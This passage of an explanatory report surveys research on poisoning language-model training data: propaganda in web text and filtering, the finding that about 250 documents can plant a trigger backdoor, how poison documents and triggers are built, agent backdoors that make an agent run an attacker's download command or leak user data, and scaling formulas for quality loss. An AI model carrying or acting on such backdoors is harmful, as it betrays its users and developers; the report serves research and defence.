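Much more text from state media than from Pravda has reached training data so far. State media account for up to 17.8% of FineWeb's Uyghur web text, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). So text from a government can shift a model through training, but nobody has yet shown that the Pravda network has done so. Judging by the audits, live search better explains most of the network's appearances in chatbots' answers.

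The remedy depends on this distinction. A company can block a site from its chatbot's searches the day it learns about the site, but the effect of text the model was trained on stays in its parameters unless later training changes them.

### Filtering out propaganda

A developer can also remove propaganda before training. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) did this in *TildeOpen LLM*, for a model covering 34 European languages. They first filtered the data using lists of banned domains, such as those published by Latvia's media regulator, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what remained. They then sorted the Russian text into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of Russian documents. This must also have removed honest writing on those subjects, including writing that would have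 contradicted the propaganda.

Blocking domains is a weak defense because propaganda spreads beyond the sites that produce it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes. For *SWARM* (2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the marked results because many were on mainstream sites.

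Judging each page by its content worked better but still produced many errors. The best language model scored 0.73 on a measure that combines the share of propaganda a filter finds with the share of flagged pages that are propaganda. If the two shares were equal, the filter would miss 27% of the propaganda, and 27% of the pages it removed would not be propaganda. Smaller models, which a developer could more easily afford to run on billions of pages, often mistook an article about a narrative for one that endorsed it.

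Errors of this kind do more harm in languages with little text. Bergmanis and colleagues had 397 billion tokens of English but only 9.8 billion of Latvian. A million planted tokens would be 0.00025% of the English text and 0.01% of the Latvian, where far fewer accurate pages would contradict them. To make up for the shortage, the developers used the Latvian text more than twice during training, so the model would also have trained more than twice on any propaganda that got through the filters.

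## 250 documents in a language model's pretraining text

A 2025 experiment on 72 language models found that a simple backdoor takes about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of how much clean text is in the pretraining data. Before then, researchers who poisoned pretraining text usually reported the amount as a percentage. A percentage makes sense if clean text dilutes the poison, which would make models trained on more text harder to attack.

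### The 0.1% assumption

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison in pretraining text survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters and let the attacker write 0.1% of the tokens. Three of their four attacks used a trigger to try to make the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another, or a false claim over a true one, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

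All the attacks except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect after the models had learned to be helpful and safe. The gibberish attack worked best, on up to 100% of prompts, and was still clearly effective when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

They considered 0.1% achievable because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they used, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of the data. But 0.1% of a large dataset is a lot of text, a billion tokens for every trillion.

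Developers normally train larger models on more text. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal after the model that popularised it, is to use 20 training tokens per parameter. The table shows how many poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each would make up 0.1% of the training text under this rule, and what share 250 of them would make up.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
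|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If an attack required a fixed percentage of the training data, poisoning the largest of these models would take 22 times as many documents as poisoning the smallest. Zhang and colleagues could not tell from their experiments whether the percentage or the count mattered. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always a million tokens.

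### Seventy-two models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of the four sizes in the table and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, or 24 with the three amounts of poison. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

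The half-size and double-size datasets were needed because larger models learn from fewer examples. If the amount of text had always grown with model size, this faster learning could have hidden any dilution caused by the extra text.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document. Next came the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, followed by 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens. That is longer than the recipe suggests, probably because the models' own software split the random fragments into smaller pieces. The total for 250 documents is

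250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest's.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. A website owner might use such a backdoor to make chatbots useless whenever they read the site's pages. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior mainly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. They gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a value of 100 means the average token had a probability of about 1%. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

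With 250 documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The larger models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 150 poisoned documents, whether the dataset contained 250 or 500, so the runs with 100 may have ended just before the attack would have worked.

The smallest model was, if anything, the hardest to poison. With 250 poisoned documents, its perplexity rose late in training, by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. Poisoning it took about the same number of documents whether it was trained on half the usual amount of text, the usual amount or double, so quadrupling the clean text made little difference even when the model's size stayed the same.

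### Language switching and the spacing of poison

Making a model output gibberish is an unusually crude goal, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Because full training runs are expensive, they took copies of the open model Pythia 6.9B, which its developers had published from many stages of its training, and continued training them with poison added. In the poisoned text, the trigger was three Latin-sounding words, followed by 300 tokens of German.

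A model processes its training text in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 passages each. The researchers varied how many poisoned passages a batch contained and how often such batches occurred, so that the overall poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had trained on.

When poison filled half of a batch instead of a tenth, the model had to train on more of it before the backdoor worked. Souly and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments and that each batch provides only one, however much poison it contains. The effect would matter little to most attackers, because nearly all of 250 documents scattered at random over Pythia's 143,000 batches would fall in different batches.

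In another test, they took three copies of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches, and trained each one further on batches of only poisoned text. All three switched languages reliably after four of these batches, although the last had trained on about four times as much clean text as the first.

Four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned passages, far more than 250. The number an attacker needs therefore stays nearly constant as clean text is added, but it depends on the backdoor and on how the poison is inserted.

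### Clean training after the poison

When Souly and colleagues continued training several poisoned copies of Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches, the German backdoor slowly became less reliable. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had arranged the poison, but they had only three arrangements to compare, so they drew no conclusion about why.

After five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training, the attack's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean text that followed, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean text as the one before. This decline is less of a problem for an attacker whose documents are scattered throughout the dataset, because some of them will come near the end.

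Further training on clean text also made the backdoor harder to discover. Immediately after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. A little clean training largely stopped this, but the real trigger still worked. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned copy scored within one percentage point of the clean model.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

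Contractors often write fine-tuning datasets, which are much smaller than pretraining datasets. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, they included one that showed a refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. They mixed these with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless examples.

The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. One formula that they fitted to the results is

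success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

for *b* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The required share falls from 3% to 0.034%. Other formulas might fit as well, so it is a summary of these experiments and not a law.

The researchers found a similar result when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

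Training settings changed the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 examples, the number needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, to a sixteenth. With Llama, poison worked best when they spread it evenly through the training data and was mostly ineffective when all of it came first. Enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

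Other researchers have since found that a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough in fine-tuning, regardless of dataset size. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, added one word to harmful requests and paired them with only the answer "Sure", so the dataset contained no harmful answers. After training on about 50 such examples, the models almost always answered "Sure" when a request contained the word, with little difference between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples or between models with one and eight billion parameters. The Llama models often went on to give a harmful answer, whereas GPT-3.5 usually stopped after "Sure". A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that a small, constant number of examples was also enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier.

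The threshold can be much higher for other behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately in 161 training runs. They agreed that the number of poisoned examples decides whether a backdoor takes hold, but theirs never took hold with fewer than 750.

### Why honest text does not dilute a trigger

These experiments measured how many poisoned documents an attack needs, but they did not show why clean text makes so little difference. The likely reason is that clean text contains no examples of the trigger. A language model learns to predict the next token from the text before it. The most relevant evidence for what follows a trigger is what followed it in the training text, and only the attacker wrote text containing the trigger.

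A simplified model could predict text just by counting what followed the trigger in its training data. If 250 documents contain the trigger and gibberish follows it in all of them, this model predicts gibberish with a probability of 250/250, or 100%. Adding a billion honest documents leaves that fraction unchanged, because none of them contains the trigger.

More honest text does dilute a false claim if honest authors also discuss its subject. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents with the wrong opening date for a bridge, while one honest document in a million gives the right date. In a dataset of ten million documents, ten give the right date, and the model gives the false date a probability of 250/260, or 96%. In a dataset of a billion, 1,000 give the right date, and the probability falls to 250/1,250, or 20%.

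A real language model stores everything it learns in the same parameters rather than keeping separate counts, so clean text can weaken a backdoor without contradicting it, as it did in the tests with Pythia. This may also be why a few poisoned documents are not enough to create a backdoor. But the weakening was slow, and when poison is scattered throughout a dataset, new poisoned documents keep reinforcing the backdoor.

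A model can learn a backdoor from a dataset in which nearly every source is honest, because the honest sources don't contain the trigger. A thousand reliable newspapers can correct a false report about an election, but they provide no evidence about what should follow a phrase they have never printed. They also supply the ordinary knowledge that lets the poisoned model pass its tests.

A larger dataset may even be easier to poison, because it includes more pages where an attacker could have planted text. Suppose an attacker has put poisoned documents on 10,000 pages. A developer who collects a random 1% of the web gets about 100 of them, a number that failed in every test by Souly and colleagues. A developer who collects 5% gets about 500, which worked at every model size tested. The poisoned share is the same in both datasets. This is a hypothetical argument rather than a measured result,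 and it assumes that filtering removes the same share of the poison from both datasets.

Filtering helps against an attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, because the attacker has to plant more than 250 for 250 to get through. Replacing text from unknown sources with trustworthy text also forces the attacker to plant more, but adding trustworthy text without removing anything does not.

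Anthropic argues that attackers are limited less by the exact number of documents they need than by the difficulty of getting any chosen page into the dataset. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. The results on spacing suggest that one long page might work less well than 250 separate ones if all its text fell in a few batches, though Souly and colleagues did not test this.

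### When clean examples strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor rather than dilute it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor hardly worked until they added clean examples.

Their simplest case uses handwritten digits. They took a network that could already read digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The network could learn from these that a patch means 7, or that the digits 0 to 4 are now called 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers later added the patch to those digits, the network read them as 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without a patch to the training data raised the rate to 60.5%, because the network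 could no longer fit the data by calling every 0 to 4 a 7. Adding the same number of extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, an open language model. A copy of the model, instructed to speak German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but they carried faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for just as many steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

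Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model in which the trained model can attribute the German to either the task or the name. The share of the behaviour that appears when the name does is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*𝒸))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*𝒸 are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists attributing the poisoned behavior to the task and to the name, respectively. For illustration, they are set to 50 and 1,500, with *c* larger because a name is a small part of a prompt. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 5,000 clean examples of the same kind raises *L* to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 3%.

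Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so their result does not show that ordinary web text strengthens a backdoor planted during pretraining. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poison. General instruction data had a weaker effect in one experiment and none in two others. The effect also weakened once poison became so rare that the average batch held less than one poisoned example, as is normal in an attack with 250 documents. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of fine-tuning data alone and finds that it does nothing cannot conclude that the same will be true in a larger dataset.

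### Claims that honest text contradicts

When honest sources do cover a subject, planting a belief tends to take more text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) further trained models on generated documents that presented a false claim as true. The models typically began to accept the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, a total of one to five million tokens, and implausible claims took more. The gibberish backdoor took 420,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the backdoor experiment trained models from scratch instead of modifying finished ones.

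When training texts conflict, however, the number of documents on each side does not entirely determine what a model learns. Language models trained on conflicting answers tend to prefer the correct one, according to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that models also learn more readily from formal text with few spelling mistakes when sources conflict, apparently because such text tends to agree with most of the data. That would help honest reference works against careless spam, but a propagandist can also write formally.

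The clearest evidence against a fixed count comes from an attack without a trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on short answers written by another model with a hidden bias toward Catholicism. An attack with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The count doubled but the share stayed at 40%, so the share determined success in this attack.

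That fits the explanation based on triggers, because the attack aimed to change the model's answers in general, and every clean example showed the model how to answer without the bias. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports preference shifts that were also planted without a trigger, but they are mixed evidence. At the higher poisoning rates, the shifts were roughly stable across model sizes, as expected if the poisoned share of the data determines the effect. At the lowest rate, the larger models, which had read more poisoned text in total, shifted further. Clean text probably dilutes poison more when more of it is relevant to the same question.

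### How far the result extends

Souly and colleagues used about 22 times as much training text in their largest standard run as in their smallest, a wide enough range to rule out that this backdoor requires a fixed percentage of poisoned text. Their largest dataset was still small by current standards. The open dataset from which Zhang and colleagues took their text has three trillion tokens, more than eleven times as many. If 250 documents were also enough to backdoor a model trained on that dataset, they would make up about 0.000014% of it, but Souly and colleagues did not test this.

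They also did not put the 72 models through the later training that a commercial chatbot receives. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor could survive such training, but the smallest amount of poisoned text that clearly worked in their tests was a million tokens, more than twice what 250 documents contain.

The German backdoor was less durable. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples were enough to bring the rate below 30%. The examples did not contain the trigger, but they targeted the unwanted behaviour directly. Safety training already covers harmful requests, but a developer would be less likely to think of targeting a behaviour nobody expects.

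Both pretraining backdoors were also simple. The forum post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* treats it as an open question whether more sophisticated behaviour requires more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) later suggested that it can, since even 50,000 documents rarely produced a backdoor in a model trained to act as an agent. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, consider a general loss of quality with no trigger, and still measure the damage against the poisoned share of the data.

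## Agent backdoors and general loss of quality: when the share still matters

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to make a language model write gibberish, which is about the simplest thing a backdoor can make it do. They left open whether more complicated behaviour takes more poison. Agents are a harder test because they are models that act on a user's computer, for example by writing commands that the computer runs. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent write a command chosen by an attacker, even if all its later training was clean.

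### From web text to a command-line agent

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then turned each model into an agent by training it on about 144,000 examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers about safety, and finally by trial and error on 200 command-line tasks that a program could grade.

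The attacker's command downloads a program from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so a model that has memorised this one command lets the attacker run any program.

One of the two triggers was a string of characters that ordinary text does not contain, so an attacker would have to put it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was a kind of file path that people at a particular company would mention anyway, so the attacker would have nothing left to do once the model is trained. The table gives the success rates after all the clean training.

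| Parameters | Natural trigger, one attempt | Natural trigger, 32 attempts | Rare trigger, one attempt | Rare trigger, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

An agent's answers vary by chance, so the researchers gave it each of about 1,000 requests 32 times. The one-attempt figure is the share of all answers that contained the attacker's command, and the 32-attempt figure is the share of requests for which at least one answer did. The 32-attempt figure is more relevant when an attacker needs to succeed only once against an agent that many people use. The one-attempt figure, which is lower, is closer to the risk in a single request.

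The successes were concentrated in certain requests. In one run with the rare trigger, 4.0% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers contained the command, and at least one of 32 attempts succeeded for 20.0% of requests. If every request had carried the same 4% risk, that second figure would have been 1 − 0.96³², or 73%.

Each figure in the table is an average of three runs with different random seeds, and the runs varied widely. With the natural trigger and 32 attempts, the middle-sized model's results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The largest model's ranged only from 87.9% to 96.7%, so its advantage is clear. With the rare trigger, the ranges of neighbouring sizes overlap, but the smallest model's range (0% to 3.6%) is just below the largest model's (3.8% to 20.0%).

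Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Without a trigger, at most 0.06% of the trained agents' answers contained the command, and the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean ones on general benchmarks after pretraining.

The way the poison was written mattered as much as its amount. The results above come from ordinary-looking documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. When the poison instead consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command, the attack's success rate on the largest model with the natural trigger was 3.2% rather than 92.7%, at the same 0.1% share of poison. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a learned way of replying but do not contradict a fact the model has read. Any minimum dose therefore applies to one way of writing the poison, and a more effective way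 could lower it.

### What later training removes

Clean training made this backdoor more effective at first. With the natural trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model over 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the model had learned from examples. The two later stages hardly changed the rate. After pretraining, the model had learned the rule from web text but not the format in which users address an agent. With the rare trigger, the rate rose from 0.4% to 13.1% over the same period and was 10.5% after the last stage.

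Some other pretraining backdoors do not survive, such as the one for harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues tested. The trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text. They had apparently learned to respond unusually to the trigger, but not to give a useful harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models had not trained long enough to learn such a complicated pattern.

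Backdoors that an attacker adds by fine-tuning can be fragile too. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning on clean data cut the success rate of simple backdoors to below 5% in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where they had worked poorly to begin with.

A developer can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) took an agent that already had a backdoor and planted a second one, whose trigger the defender knew. Across 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Training the agent to behave normally when the second trigger appeared then removed almost all the rest. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only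 about 36% of them. These backdoors came from fine-tuning, so it remains open whether the method would remove one that a model learned from half a million web documents.

A backdoored agent has to write its command before the command can do harm, whatever the trigger. A developer can therefore have a person or another program check risky commands before they run, as Hu and colleagues recommend. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds that the damage depends on the agent's permissions, so a backdoored agent cannot delete protected files if it has no right to change them.

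### Smaller doses

In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. They also trained the largest model with less poison, using the rare trigger.

| Share of tokens | Poisoned documents | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 3.96% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 0.07% | 1.4% |

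Even 2,500 documents had an effect that persisted through all the clean training. The agent never wrote the command for the same tasks without the trigger, so accidents don't explain the 1.4%. These documents are about 200 tokens each, so together they contain roughly as much text as the 250 much longer ones in the gibberish experiment.

But the backdoor's strength depended heavily on the dose. Cutting the poison to a tenth reduced the success rate over 32 attempts to a twenty-fifth of its earlier level. When Zhang and colleagues made the same cut in their gibberish attack, from 0.1% to 0.01% of 100 billion tokens, the attack worked about as well as before. So a gibberish backdoor is close to full strength at a dose where the rare-trigger agent backdoor almost always fails.

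Each row of the table describes a single run, and the two lowest rates correspond to 14 and 8 requests out of 1,000, so the apparent advantage of the smaller dose may well be chance. The table's run at 0.1% was also the most successful of three at that dose. The least successful reached 3.8%, and the fall from that rate to 0.8% is about fivefold. More poison almost certainly helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

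These runs also cannot separate the effect of count from that of share, because the dataset was always the same size and ten times as many documents meant ten times the share. Hu and colleagues trained further models on datasets that grew with the model to save computing power, so the same number of documents made up a different share of each dataset. The table below gives success rates over 32 attempts, again from single runs, and includes the two lower doses from the previous table.

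| Parameters | Training tokens | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Natural | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Natural | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
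| 4 billion | 100 billion | Natural | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |

No model learned a working backdoor from 250 documents. The comparison with the earlier gibberish experiment is a little unfair, because 250 of these short documents contain only about 50,000 tokens, against 420,000 in that experiment. But even 2,500 of them did not produce a working backdoor with the natural trigger at either size tested.

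In the column for 50,000 documents, success rises and then falls as the models get larger, which neither the count nor the share explains alone. Success should keep rising if only the count mattered and larger models learned more easily from it, and it should keep falling if only the share mattered, because the same documents make up 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01% of the three datasets. The 20.8% is especially odd, since three models of that size reached only 0.3% to 9.4% when they trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the share. The larger amount of clean text in those three runs may have weakened the backdoor, or the single run that reached 20.8% may have been lucky.

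Hu and colleagues have established that the dose matters for agents, but not whether its effect depends on the number or the share of poisoned documents. To find out, someone would have to train one size of model on datasets of different sizes with the same poison, and repeat each run several times. In a dataset of three trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 15 million documents of this length to reach a dose of 0.1%. If the number matters rather than the share, 500,000 might still be enough.

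Larger models may be more vulnerable to poisoning. With 100 billion tokens and 0.1% poison, the attack's average success rate rose with every increase in model size, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. However, their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and the experiment left out a further stage of training on selected high-quality text that commercial developers often add.

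### Complicated aims during fine-tuning

An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data needs far less poison. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) reports that a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success. Such demonstrations already take the same form as the agent's later work, and much less training follows that could weaken what the model learns from them.

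During fine-tuning, a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough for attacks with more complicated aims than making a model produce gibberish. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack in which one contributor's poisoned examples make a model reveal other people's training examples almost word for word. One hundred poisoned examples worked about equally well as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples and their share fell from 4% to 1%. A fourfold range is narrow, but the result suggests that a complicated aim does not by itself make the share decisive.

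Extra poison can still help an attack even when the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested attacks that bias a model's answers on one kind of task. Doubling the poison from 10 to 20 examples (1% to 2% of the training set) raised the success rate in seven of eight set-ups, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%. Both doses were apparently too small for the success rate to have levelled off. Because count and share doubled together, this test also cannot show which of them caused the increase.

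### General loss of quality

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder and colleagues measured this harm by the model's perplexity (how poorly it predicts a text) on clean text that it had not trained on. If poison raises the perplexity from 20 to 21, the relative increase, Δ, is 21/20 − 1 = 5%.

Halder and colleagues found that the increase approximately followed the formula

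Δ = *C* · ε^*a*

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, *C* sets the overall size of the harm, and *a* sets how quickly the harm shrinks as the dose falls.

A simple argument predicts that *a* should be 2. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and its error is θ² on clean text and (θ − 1)² on poison. Clean text alone would put θ at 0, and poison alone at 1. With a poisoned share of ε, training minimises

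(1 − ε) · θ² + ε · (θ − 1)²

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The error on clean text is then ε². With 1% poison, the parameter moves by 0.01 but the error rises by only 0.0001, because an error curve is nearly flat at its lowest point. Halder and colleagues prove that the same square law generally holds in models with many parameters, as long as the error changes smoothly and rises in every direction away from the best setting.

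The effect of a small dose depends heavily on the exponent. If 10% poison raised perplexity by 10%, the formula would give these increases for smaller doses.

| Exponent *a* | Increase with 1% poison | Increase with 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 0.32% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 1% |

A developer can almost ignore a poisoned share of 0.1% if *a* is 2, but if *a* is 0.5, that share does a tenth as much harm as a share of 10%.

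To measure *a*, Halder and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on about 9 to 40 billion tokens. The poisoned data were conversations in which an assistant answered a trigger with random characters or in French. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design at the same point in training, testing both on clean text.

The exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. At the end of the planned training, both *a* and *C* were higher in larger models, so the harm to a larger model starts higher but shrinks faster as the dose falls. The exponent started near 1 in both smaller and larger models, then fell in the smaller ones and rose in the larger ones as training continued. A single estimate of how much a given share of poison lowers quality would therefore be wrong for most models.

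Halder and colleagues use a model in which each training example carries information about only one parameter to explain why the square law can fail. If each parameter has just a few clean examples, one poisoned example can badly distort its parameter. Doubling the poison then doubles the number of distorted parameters, so the total harm grows in proportion to ε. If each parameter has thousands of clean examples, the poison moves every parameter a little, and the harm grows with ε², as in the example with θ.

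In the full version, some clean examples carry far more information than others, and the training method caps the influence of any one example. A high cap lets the rare, informative examples contribute more but also gives the poison more influence. The best cap depends on the amount of poison, and this dependence lowers both exponents. In one case the researchers simulated, the exponents were 0.5 with scarce data and 1 with ample data. Scarce honest data therefore make small doses more harmful in general, not only when the attacker picks a subject that nobody else writes about.

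For language models, they propose that training time plays the part of the cap. A model quickly learns whatever strongly affects its error, and takes much longer over the rest. As training continues, it learns more from the clean text, but the poison's influence builds up too. If the part still to be learned shrinks with time *T* as *T*^(−*p*) and the poison's influence grows as *T*^*r*, the exponent is

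*a* = 2*p* / (*p* + *r*)

when training stops at about the point where the two effects balance. With *p* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, for example, *a* is 1.33. Measurements on one model with 168 million parameters support an assumption behind this account, but the researchers present the link to real language models as a hypothesis. They also warn that the formula may not hold for very small doses. Their own were larger than those in most studies of backdoors, so extending the curve down to 250 documents would be a guess.

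Each of their models had a fixed amount of training text, so the number of poisoned tokens rose along with the share. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, varied the two separately, with three sizes of dataset and seven levels of random corruption. They proposed that a model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, follows

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*D*^β · *Q*^γ) + *E*

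for *N* parameters and *D* tokens, where *Q* is the uncorrupted share of the data and the other letters are constants. If γ is 1, corrupting 10% of the data multiplies the middle term by 1/0.9, or 1.11, and corrupting 1% multiplies it by 1.01. These factors are the same for a billion tokens and a trillion, so in this formula the share determines the relative harm. For small shares the harm is also roughly proportional to the dose, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 instead of 2.

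### Count and share for different kinds of harm

| Attacker's aim | More poison, same clean text | More clean text, same poison |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Works from about 250 documents, then soon levels off | Little effect |
| An agent running the attacker's command | Still becoming stronger between 50,000 and 500,000 documents | Not yet known |
| Lower quality in general | Harm grows as a power of the share | Harm shrinks |

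Adding clean text therefore helps defend against general damage. If a developer has 99 billion clean tokens and a billion poisoned ones, adding another 900 billion clean tokens lowers the poisoned share from 1% to 0.1%. With an exponent between 1 and 2, that reduces the harm to between a tenth and a hundredth of its original level. The added text would do almost nothing against a gibberish backdoor, and there are too few experiments on agents to tell how much it would help against agent backdoors.

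The danger of a given poisoning rate depends on the attacker's aim. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.01% poison was enough to create a gibberish backdoor at nearly full strength. In the one agent tested with that dose and a rare trigger, the attacker's command appeared in 0.04% of answers. If the same amount of poison only lowered general quality, perplexity would rise by 0.01%, assuming an exponent of 1 and the illustrative figures above. That is far too little to notice.

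## Crowd ratings and user feedback

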